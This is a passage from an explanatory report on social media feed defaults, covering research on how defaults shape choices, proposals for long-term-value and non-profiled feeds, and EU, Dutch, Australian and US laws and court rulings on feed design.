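A feed without personal data has to apply one standard to everyone. People who had seen little hatred before saw more of it in Kalra's random posts. A platform could remove hateful posts for all users, but people disagree about where hateful speech begins, and a stricter rule would remove posts that some users value. Personalisation lets people with different tolerances use the same platform, but it also lets some of them see more of what others find intolerable.

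Protection from targeted pressure is the hardest to combine with personalisation, because the same records can serve good and bad purposes. The viewing history that shows Ruth enjoys documentaries on Sundays also shows that she is easiest to keep watching after midnight. A platform could promise to use her history only to find documentaries, but she has no way to check. A ban on using her history at all would be simpler to enforce, though she would lose some good recommendations.

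## What should a person get who chooses nothing?

Few people will weigh up data use, objectives and control before they open an app. Most will use the feed that appears, so the choice of default could matter more than any other setting. How much more depends on how likely people are to keep the default.

### The evidence on defaults

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. According to *In the Literature* (2005), 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when there was no default. Anyone could change the answer with a mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

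Across many experiments, the effect is smaller but still large. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out choices, covering 73,675 people. When the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the reverse. Defaults influenced consumer purchases more and environmental choices less.

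The researchers, who included Johnson, tested three explanations for why people keep a default:

- Keeping it takes less effort than changing it.
- People take it as advice from whoever set it.
- It becomes the reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained raters judged how much each study's design would make the default seem like advice, set a reference point, or make choosing something else take effort. Defaults had larger effects where the design implied advice or set a reference point, but effort made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, because the raters judged descriptions of the studies, not what participants thought. If the finding is right, moving the switch between feeds to the home screen won't remove the default's influence. Users' trust in the platform may matter more, since Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less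 effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

### Later doubts about the size of the effect

Defaults are one kind of nudge, and researchers disagree about whether nudges work. A 2022 review by Mertens and colleagues put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this and got an average of 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range was 0 to 0.43, so the data are consistent with either no average effect or a substantial one.

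Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog reanalysis, objects that the correction assumes true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because 91% of the published effects are positive, this assumption leads the correction to infer many missing negative ones. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, far fewer results would have to be missing. The blog also calculates from Maier and colleagues' model that effects in the intended direction average 0.26. This is less reassuring than it looks, because if nudges backfired as often as they worked, and their effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, the ones that worked would still average 0.24.

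Both sides accept that effects differ greatly from one nudge to another, so an average can't show what would happen in a feed.

A default can also matter less over time. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how such policies affected savings at nine American firms. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as early research did, suggested a gain of 2.6% of income, but the long-run gain was 0.6%. Employees without the default raised their contributions on their own, and many people cashed out their savings when they changed jobs. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase in contributions and 29% the third, whereas earlier research had reported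 about 85%.

Organ donation has a similar complication, because registering a donor doesn't guarantee a donation. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, found more donations in opt-out countries, but those countries may also have different hospitals, religions and laws. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed five countries before and after they switched to opt-out and found no increase in donations from people who had died. One likely reason is that relatives often still have to agree. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* reports a possible side effect, a 29% fall in living donors, apparently because people believed the new default had met the need for organs.

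A feed default affects what people see more directly than an organ donation default affects donations, which also depend on relatives and hospitals. Still, a platform that changed its default and found that 95% of users kept the new setting would have learned very little about whether they were better off.

### How many people leave a feed's default?

Good public data on this are scarce. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news on X, found that 24.0% of the tweets participants saw came from the default algorithmic feed and 9.4% from the chronological feed, with the rest coming from other parts of the site. The default therefore supplied about 72% of the tweets seen in the two feeds. But 43% of participants saw tweets in both, so many people use an alternative when it is easy to reach.

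Bluesky, a smaller network, has the opposite default and shows people only posts from the accounts they follow. Users can choose from tens of thousands of other feeds. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, found that under 3% of users (139,000 of 5 million) had publicly liked any of them. More people probably use these feeds, because they can read a feed without liking it.

Most people on each network may therefore be using its default, even though the two defaults are opposites. This fits the view that defaults strongly influence what people use, but people who dislike algorithmic feeds may also have joined Bluesky to avoid them. A platform could test the two explanations by randomly assigning new users one of the two defaults and counting how many switch.

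People use optional safeguards much less than optional feeds. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026), Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use a "take a break" feature they had to turn on themselves.

If an alternative is hard to use, its low take-up doesn't show that people like the default. EU DisinfoLab (2025) reported that Instagram users on Android had to go through several menus to reach a feed without profiling, and that the app switched them back each time they opened it. Dutch users have been able to keep their choice of feed since January 2026, after the campaign group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court.

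### The default in "Better Feeds"

Moehring and colleagues want the default to serve long-term user value, meaning people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. They let each platform decide how to measure this, but they rank the evidence it could use, roughly as follows:

1. What people ask for through settings and controls, which Moehring and colleagues consider the most robust evidence.
2. The accounts people choose to follow, if they have set nothing.
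3. Answers to surveys.
4. Predictions that extend some users' settings or survey answers to everyone else.

They also suggest that small groups of users could deliberate about what the feed should favour. If Ruth had blocked videos of arguments, the platform would follow that choice. If she had only followed a documentary channel, the platform could treat that as a sign of what she wants. If she had done neither, it could estimate her wishes from the answers of similar users. Her viewing history would not be enough by itself, because predictions of long-term value need support from wishes that people have expressed. As an outside check, Moehring and colleagues propose surveying people about whether they regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control of it.

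Moehring and colleagues would set the default according to the user's age and country. In the United States, where constitutional protection of speech limits what legislators can require, they would make platforms offer adults a feed built for long-term value, but would make it the default only for minors. An American adult who chose nothing could still get a feed built for engagement. Elsewhere, the long-term feed would be everyone's default, "even if it means sacrificing short-term engagement", as they write in a guide for EU policymakers.

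Under the proposal, a platform that doesn't know enough about what minors value would have to give them a feed without personalisation. This fallback is partly an incentive for companies to find out what young people value, because personalisation is worth a lot to those companies. The proposal has no equivalent fallback for adults.

The group's complaint that engagement or chronological ranking is a false choice also matters tactically. If a law requires only a chronological alternative, people may try it, dislike it and go back. The company can then claim that its users prefer engagement ranking, though they have rejected only one of many alternatives. Even a feed that uses no profiling could rank posts by what users in general say they value, instead of by date.

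### A default without behavioural profiling

People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, drafted by Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, proposes a stricter default. Under it, a large platform could personalise a feed only with information that people provide for that purpose, such as a list of interests or a tap on "show me less". It could not infer interests from what they watch or how long they pause.

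The proposal would also raise the ranking of credible sources and of posts that please people who are very different from one another. Platforms would have to drop infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications that are on by default. These rules might help Ruth more than a new ranking would, because the next argument would no longer start by itself.

Such a feed cannot be personalised for someone who states no preferences. A beekeeper who never listed beekeeping as an interest might never see a video about it, but would have much more privacy than with the long-term feed in "Better Feeds", which could learn from the beekeeper's behaviour. The platform would still decide which sources are credible, and that decision would shape most of the feed for people who state no preferences. People vs Big Tech acknowledge that changes to ranking can cause new harms, and want platforms to test the measures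 before introducing them.

### Four defaults compared

| Default | What a silent user gets | Who decides | How easily the user can reverse it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement feed | Posts they will probably react to | The platform | Easily, if the switch is prominent and lasting, though accounts they followed because of it remain | Time they may regret |
| Follow-only feed | New posts from accounts they follow | The user, and whoever posts most often | Easily, if the platform offers another feed | Less discovery and less use |
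| Long-term value feed | Posts the platform thinks they would endorse | The platform, guided by what users tell it | Easily in principle, but they may not notice that it suits them badly | Research, and probably some advertising |
| Forced choice | Nothing until they answer | The user, from the platform's list | Easily, if the app asks again later | Everyone's attention, and some uninformed choices |

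The follow-only feed comes closest to letting silent users decide, because they have already chosen whom to follow. It works worst for newcomers. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), by the network's designers, points out that recommendations are especially important for people who don't yet follow many accounts. A platform could start newcomers on a list of popular or recommended posts, but then it would be choosing for them.

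Of the possible defaults, the long-term value feed is meant to offer the most to users who choose nothing, but it also requires them to trust the platform the most and attracts the most objections.

### Is it paternalistic?

A platform that ranks by what people would want on reflection could be accused of thinking it knows better than they do. The usual reply is that every feed has a default, so someone has to pick one, but that doesn't justify picking this one.

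A good default is whatever most people would choose if they had to. In the organ donation experiment, 79% agreed to donate when there was no default, so the opt-out default gave most people what they would have picked. A platform could let a random sample of users try two feeds for a month each, ask which they want to keep, and make the more popular one the default for everyone.

Suppose 70 of every 100 users would prefer feed A after trying both, and 30 would prefer feed B. If only one in ten people with the wrong default ever changes it, making A the default leaves 27 people with the wrong feed, while making B the default leaves 63. A is the better default, and the platform can work this out without knowing anyone's deeper interests. The 27 still have a complaint, and a switch that is easy to find and keeps its setting would reduce their number.

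If most people chose the engagement feed after a fair trial, this argument would favour keeping it. Anyone who wanted to replace it would have to defend overruling the majority, which really would be paternalistic. Paternalism is easier to justify for children, so Moehring and colleagues let platforms draw on guidance from public health authorities, as well as young users' own wishes, when deciding what serves minors.

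### Is "long-term value" too vague?

Moehring and colleagues keep the definition general so that a film service and a social network can apply it differently, but this also lets companies relabel what they already do. The guidance lets platforms rely on signals that are deliberative, clear or onerous, and its examples of deliberative and onerous signals include long watch time. By that standard, Ruth's three hours of watching car-park arguments could count as a reason to show her more of them. The accounts a person follows rank high as evidence, yet the same guidance classes follows as ambiguous because people also follow accounts they dislike.

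The requirement for expressed wishes closes much of this loophole, but the platform still chooses what to ask people. It could ask whether they are likely to come back for more videos like the last one, as Meta did, and describe the result as long-term value. The guidance even mentions daily use as one possible measure.

A narrower promise would be harder to evade. A platform could commit to reducing the share of users who say they regret the time they spent on it, and publish the exact survey question. This would leave out much of what people value, but outsiders could tell whether the platform had kept the promise.

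### Can a platform speak for people who don't answer?

Only a fraction of users change their settings or answer surveys, so the default for everyone else rests on predictions from that fraction. Suppose 5% of users answer a survey, and 80% of them want fewer political posts, but only 40% of those who don't answer do. Then 42% of all users want fewer. If the platform followed the survey majority and showed everyone fewer political posts, most of the users who didn't answer would get a change they didn't want.

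It could check for this by paying a random sample of silent users to answer. A few thousand people would be enough to reveal a gap of that size, if most of them agreed to take part. Their answers would improve the default for silent users as a group, but couldn't establish what any one silent user wants.

Opt-out organ donation has the same weakness. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates but can create uncertainty*, such laws can leave doubt about what the dead person wanted, since someone who didn't opt out may have agreed or may never have thought about it. A platform could at least record inferred wishes separately from stated ones and let anything the user later states override the inference.

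### What would it cost the platform?

Companies have good evidence that some alternative defaults reduce use. Cunningham and colleagues list tests of chronological or partly chronological feeds. In one, time on Facebook was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

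These figures measure what platforms lose by removing ranking, not what they would lose by ranking for long-term value. The five new rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed average use by less than half a minute a day on each platform, but they weren't designed to help people who feel they use a platform too much. If Ruth watches for two hours a night and wants to watch for one, a feed that served her well would halve the number of advertisements she sees. She might stay on the platform for more years as a result. Moehring and colleagues hope that long experiments would reveal such gains, but nobody has shown that the gains would cover the loss.

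According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok's leadership at first required that its new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%. A tool that helped people cut back further would fail that requirement. A company could limit a long-term value default in the same way unless someone outside the company could see the limit.

### Would a forced choice be fairer?

Making everyone choose a feed seems to avoid most of these objections. The platform doesn't impose its idea of a good feed or guess what users want, because every user chooses. It may still lose revenue, but only because users chose feeds that earn less.

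However, people who have never thought about a question tend to work out an answer when someone asks it. Johnson and Goldstein argue that people make decisions about organ donation this way, so their decisions depend on how the question is asked. A new user might choose "Posts picked for you" over "Only accounts you follow", but reverse that choice if the same options were labelled "Posts that keep you watching" and "Posts from people you know". A company could defend all four labels as accurate enough.

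The order of the options could matter too. Suppose that 60 of the 100 users from before choose carefully, while 40 tap whichever feed comes first. If feed A is first, 12 people end up with the wrong feed. If feed B is first, 28 do, which is slightly worse than making A the default without asking anyone. Showing the options in random order would leave about 20 with the wrong feed and stop the company from exploiting the order, but it wouldn't make anyone choose more carefully.

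Asking at the right time might help more. People can't compare feeds they haven't used, so a platform could give new users each feed for a week, in random order, and then ask which they want. It could ask again a year later, since their tastes may have changed. It couldn't do this for every setting, because people who face a dozen questions will start tapping through them without reading. Forced choice therefore suits one or two large decisions, such as whether the feed may use a person's viewing history, and the platform would still have to set the weights inside each feed.

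A platform that asked everyone to choose would still need a default, because some people will have no answer. When Virginia required people to make a choice about organ donation, about 24% of the first million it asked said they were undecided.

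## What do laws and courts require of feed defaults?

Few laws specify which feed a platform must show someone who makes no choice. Most require the platform to offer an alternative but let it keep its own feed as the default. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, takes this approach.

### Three rules in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a "recommender system" as any automated system that suggests items or determines their order, so a newest-first feed counts as one. Three of its articles affect people's choice of feed.

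Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists practices that may need guidance, including making one option more prominent than another and repeatedly asking people about a choice they have already made. A pop-up every morning inviting someone who had left the "For You" feed to return would probably count as the second practice.

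Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking in plain language, including why some matter more than others. A platform could probably comply by saying that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest, without revealing how many likes a reply is worth. If a platform offers several ways of ranking a feed, Article 27(3) also requires a control for switching between them at any time. People must be able to reach it directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

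Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the text in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, they must provide "at least one option" without profiling for each of their recommender systems. The article doesn't require that option to be the default, so a platform can comply while giving a profiled feed to everyone who never changes the setting.

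Article 38 also leaves the objective open, so a platform could offer a chart of its most-watched videos as the option without profiling.

Amazon objected to offering the option at all. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), it asked the EU's General Court to cancel its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to release it from the Article 38 duty. The court dismissed the case.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, goes further than Article 38 in its guidelines on how the DSA fits with the General Data Protection Regulation. EDPB (2025) advises platforms to present the options equally, to avoid nudging people towards the profiled feed, and to stop collecting and processing data for profiling while someone uses the non-profiled one. If platforms followed this advice, switching feeds would protect people's privacy as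 well as change what they see. But the guidelines are only an interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree with them.

### The feed that kept switching back

The first court ruling on these rules came from the Netherlands, where the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram in September 2025. In its summons, the group complained that Meta's profiled ranking was largely secret and that users couldn't understand it. It wanted people who had chosen another feed to be able to keep it, but did not ask the court to ban profiled ranking.

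Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, sets out four complaints:

- People could not reach the feed without profiling directly and easily.
- The apps brought back the profiled feed at the start of each session, and when people moved between sections.
- People therefore had no way to make a lasting choice.
- Anyone who switched got a different interface without some essential functions.

Because of the problem raised in the second complaint, someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the other feed each time, or 3,650 times a year.

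Bits of Freedom used a fast-track procedure because a national election was due on 29 October. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. The judge reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes deliberate action, so opening another section of the app can't count as a decision to reverse that choice. The judge also found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, contrary to Article 25. EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* quotes the court's finding that a choice that doesn't last "runs counter to the purpose of the DSA".

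The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve a user's choice of feed when they changed sections or reopened the app. Within the same period, Meta had to make the choice easy to reach where the court had found it wasn't, including on Facebook's home page and Instagram's home page on Android. The judge pointed to Meta's own comment sections as a model, because people could already switch there between "For you" and "Latest" with a tap. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

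Meta told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should lapse after the election, which was less than four weeks away. Fabbri points out that if the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to comply.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) accepted that the two-week deadline was unrealistic and suspended enforcement until 31 December. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the original ruling and far sooner than it had estimated.

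### What the appeal decided

Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its main objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagreed with the finding but said it would contest it later in full proceedings. The March 2026 judgment by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. The appeal court has not tested the reasoning behind the ruling that a choice must last, so that ruling still rests on one judge's decision in an urgent case.

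On urgency, the judges held that users' freedom to gather information needs protection outside election periods too. About 4% of users still didn't have the changes, a delay Meta blamed on bugs. The court called this a small percentage but a significant number of people, and refused to give Meta more time.

The court also doubled the maximum penalty, from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original limit after 50 days and could then have ignored the order without further penalty. It would reach the new limit after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million, which would have taken 1,000 days to reach.

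Bits of Freedom argued unsuccessfully that the "v" beside the "For You" label on Instagram's iPhone app didn't make it clear enough that people could change feeds. The judges accepted Meta's explanation that the "v" is a downward arrow, a common symbol for a menu. So a platform can apparently comply with Article 27(3) while showing the name of its preferred feed and putting the alternative in a menu. The court relied on what users could plausibly understand, although an experiment could have measured how many actually found the menu.

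The complaint about missing functions also did not succeed, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a specific claim to it. It is therefore still undecided whether a platform may make the alternative feed worse to use. This could matter as much as persistence, since a user who loses useful features by switching has a reason unrelated to ranking to switch back.

By August, Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), though the group still disputed whether Meta had made every change on time. The group had found compliance hard to check because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different versions to different people. A tester who saw the old menu couldn't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order.

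Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it may be able to restore the old design.

*Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) describes the ruling against Meta as giving users a right to set a chronological feed as their own default. A user who switches to posts from accounts they follow would still have that feed the next day. The ruling leaves Meta's profiled feed as the default for anyone who doesn't choose.

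### Beyond the Netherlands

The orders cover only Dutch users, though Articles 27 and 38 apply throughout the EU. Meta argued that the European Commission and other European regulators should handle the matter, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound because private lawsuits are one of the ways to enforce the DSA. But he thinks it raises a fair question about why the Commission had not acted. As of July 2026, the Commission had not explained what Article 27(3) requires of a feed's design.

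One reason may be that the Commission lacks data. In August 2025 its enforcement team invited bids for research on how people use ranking systems, including how often they switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling. The Commission would struggle to tell whether a control works without knowing how many people find it, try it and keep the new setting.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has made the same argument against YouTube. Its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), sent to the Belgian regulator in March, accuses the platform of breaching Articles 25, 27(3) and 38. A ruling would test how far the Dutch reasoning applies to a service where many people watch recommended videos from channels they don't follow.

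### When the design itself is the risk

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing the ranking of the profiled feed, which a platform can otherwise leave as it is so long as it offers an alternative.

The Commission used it against Meta in July 2026. In preliminary findings quoted by Fabbri, the Commission concluded that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of "addictive design" on Facebook and Instagram. It named features including highly personalised recommendations, which it said "fuel the user's urge to keep scrolling" and put the brain into "autopilot mode". This resembles the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self stays on a platform after the deliberate self wants to leave.

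The Commission had made a similar case against TikTok in February 2026. It suggested that TikTok might need to disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its ranking. TikTok rejected this description of its service and said it would contest the findings. In November the Commission issued further preliminary findings about harmful "rabbit holes" on TikTok, meaning sequences of recommendations that lead someone further into the same kind of material.

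Night-time breaks are the measure in this section closest to what Ruth asked for. They would appear by default, so she wouldn't have to find a setting.

Preliminary findings are only accusations. The company can inspect the evidence and reply, or offer commitments to settle the case. To confirm a breach, the Commission would have to show that the company had fallen short in assessing or reducing a risk, which is harder than showing that an app forgets a setting. It could then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Fabbri suggests that the Commission prefers reacting to platforms' designs to describing a compliant feed, because companies could easily challenge any such description on technical grounds.

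The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending that platforms rely more on what young people explicitly say they want than on their engagement. This is close to the "Better Feeds" proposal, but the guidelines are not binding and don't cover adults.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia has tried to make the choice of default feed hard to miss. On 8 September 2026, its government announced "My Feed, My Way" and a draft law to impose a "digital duty of care" on online services. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November.

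Accounts of Australia's feed rule differ on whether users would opt in to personalised feeds or opt out of them. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds. That would leave the personalised feed as the default. The Prime Minister of Australia's official announcement, *My feed, My Way*, describes a stronger rule, under which platforms must notify new and existing users and offer them a choice over their default feed, and users can opt in to having it include personalised recommendations. Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media* reports that the government avoided calling the rule either an opt-in or an opt-out, and expected pop-ups to ask people whether they wanted an algorithmic feed or only posts from people and pages they follow.

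The draft bill published with the announcement was much less specific. Section 26 of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would let the communications minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools". It defines these as tools that let people manage how a service's design features work for them, such as controls over recommended content. The section doesn't mention a notification or a default feed, so the minister would have to require those in a separate legal instrument.

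The government revised the bill in October to reduce the minister's powers, as The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reported. But the version that senators examined in November still included user empowerment tools, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses ministerial powers over them. So although the announced policy requires a choice between two defaults, how it works in practice will probably depend on detailed rules made under the Act.

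Those rules will need to cover people who close the notification without answering. Personalisation will be opt-out for them if they keep the personalised feed, and opt-in if they get the follow-only feed.

The draft treats personalisation as a risk whatever its purpose. It lists five design features that the law would take to have "negative behavioural impacts", including endless feeds, displays of how many people have viewed a post, and any "recommender feature". It defines a recommender feature as the ability to select material using information associated with a person's account and show it to them. A feed built from people's answers to "Was this worth your time?" would fit this definition as well as one built to keep them watching. A follow-only feed would also fit if the definition is read literally, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account.

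### Penalties, timing and objections

Australia's government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. It needed the Greens' votes in the Senate, and their amendments raised the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). A company with revenue of US$200 billion could therefore be fined up to US$10 billion. Users will also be able to sue platforms, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026).

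Under the September draft, the duty of care would begin a year after the bill received royal assent, the final step in making it law, so platforms would have to comply from late November 2027 at the earliest. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Act if his Liberal Party wins the 2028 election, so the duty may have little time to show results.

Taylor called the law "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that its vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. In September, the Liberal Party of Australia had objected in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft left too much power with the minister.

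These objections are strongest against the Act's rules on harmful material, because a platform facing a huge fine has a reason to remove anything doubtful. They are weaker against "My Feed, My Way", which doesn't require a platform to take down any post. A follow-only feed makes it harder for strangers to reach someone, but only when that person prefers it. The concern about ministerial power applies to both, since a minister who can specify the tools can also influence how platforms describe the options.

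Some researchers think the feed rule is too weak. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, one argues that people could opt out of the recommended feed but not of profiling, because the platform would still collect their data. The article calls for a safer default and for limits on what ranking systems may pursue. It also dismisses the opt-out as a toggle most people will never find. Notifying every user would largely address that last complaint, but it would not stop the profiling or provide the safer default and limits.

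An expert in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) objects that an all-or-nothing choice leaves no room for someone who wants mostly posts from accounts they follow and a few recommendations. This is the "false choice" that Moehring and colleagues criticise. The expert also notes that the draft could allow more nuanced tools, so the minister could require a platform to offer a third option or a limit on how many recommended posts appear.

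### Laws that set the default themselves

An Irish bill would turn off some personalised recommendations by default on video-sharing platforms. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), from a small left-wing party, describes a ban on showing adults recommendations based on profiling or sensitive personal data unless they have opted in and had other options. Users under 18, and anyone whose age the platform doesn't know, would get no algorithmic recommendations.

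Platforms can usually profile users who do nothing, but under the bill they would have to persuade people to agree first. That would give platforms a reason to explain the benefits of profiling, but also a reason to keep asking. Article 25 of the DSA could limit the repeated requests. Adults who refused an age check would lose the option of personalisation, so protecting their viewing history could require them to give up other private information.

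In the United States, state legislatures have mostly confined such defaults to children. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Under both laws, whether a feed is addictive depends mainly on whether the platform chooses or orders posts using information associated with the user or their device, not on the feed's effects. Exceptions include posts from accounts the minor follows. The definition could therefore cover a personalised feed that encourages teenagers to stop scrolling at ten o'clock, but might not cover a popularity chart designed to keep them up all night.

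New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the detailed rules, which she proposed in September 2025. Until January 2027, California's law applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From then on, platforms must establish users' ages with reasonable confidence.

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which took effect in July 2025, requires platforms to disclose how they assess what users regard as high-quality content and how those assessments affect ranking. This disclosure requirement does not oblige platforms to give users' judgements more weight.

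### Is choosing an objective protected speech?

American companies argue that ordering posts is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws, the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own content standards. But the majority said it was not addressing feeds that respond only to how users behave and give them what they appear to want.

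A company that defends engagement ranking as neutral, saying its software merely follows people's behaviour, weakens its claim to be expressing a view of its own. A platform that promotes credible news or compassionate comments has a stronger claim, because it has made an editorial judgement. A law requiring such an objective would therefore be harder to defend than a law giving users control, because the latter doesn't have the state decide what they see.

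NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law before it took effect. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it. The judges blocked a rule about displaying likes, but held that NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed restrictions on behalf of all its members, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works. Individual companies can still bring their own cases, and a court may have to examine what a ranking system is built to do before deciding whether a state can restrict it.

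### Option, default or objective

The table compares the main rules by what they control.

| Rule | What it controls | What a silent user gets |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 38 | Whether a feed without profiling exists | The platform's usual feed |
| DSA Article 27(3), as the Dutch court applied it | Whether people can find the alternative and keep it | The platform's usual feed |
| "My Feed, My Way" | Whether the platform asks people to choose a default | Depends on the detailed rules |
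| Irish bill (proposed) | The default for adults on video platforms | Recommendations without profiling |
| California and New York laws | The default for minors | A feed that makes little or no use of their data, unless a parent consents |
| DSA duty to reduce risks | The design of the feed, including its objective | The platform's usual feed, with any changes needed to reduce the risks |

Most of these rules regulate personal data or the choice between feeds. Such rules are easier to write and enforce than rules about objectives. A tester can close and reopen an app to check whether a setting was saved, and an engineer can check whether a ranking uses someone's viewing history. It is much harder to prove what a neural network has learned to optimize for, or that a different objective would have served people better.

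A law about data can indirectly change what a feed optimises for. If it stops a platform from predicting what will keep each person watching, the platform may have less reason to optimise for that, though it can still promote whatever keeps the average person watching.

The DSA's duty to reduce risks is the only rule in the table that could force a platform to change its objective for adults who haven't made a choice about their feed. But the Commission would assess whether the feed causes harm, so a harmless feed would pass even if it were full of things its users didn't value.

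## How can outsiders check what a platform optimises?

If a platform announces that its feed now serves what its users value, those users cannot tell from their phones whether this is true. The ranking runs on the company's servers, engineers change it dozens or hundreds of times a year, and each person sees only their own feed.

### What accountability requires

Companies often answer doubts about what their platforms optimise by publishing information, but accountability requires more than that. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

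A company's blog post about its feed doesn't meet this definition of accountability, because the company addresses it to nobody in particular and can ignore any questions that follow. Asking a panel of users what the feed should favour doesn't meet it either, because the platform is collecting advice before it acts, while accountability concerns what it has already done.

Some consequence has to be possible, or the company is just volunteering information. It doesn't have to be a fine, and the forum doesn't have to impose it itself. Bovens points out that audit offices can expose waste but usually leave it to parliament to put pressure on a minister. Similarly, a researcher who showed that a feed didn't match its description could leave the penalty to a regulator.

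Outsiders can check a platform's claim only if evidence could show it to be false. A survey could refute "fewer of our users will regret their time here next year", for example, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute "our feed serves your values".

### Publishing inputs and weights

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their ranking. When Moehring and colleagues reviewed these explanations in March 2025, they found long lists of signals and very little about how much each one counted. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said engagement signals had the highest. No platform disclosed the metrics it used to judge whether its ranking was working.

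Moehring and colleagues want platforms to list every source of data they use, including data from the company's other products, so that people know whether their Google searches affect what YouTube shows them. Platforms would also list everything that counts towards a post's score and say which quartile each weight falls in. The researchers prefer quartiles to exact figures because raw weights are hard to interpret and companies may claim them as trade secrets.

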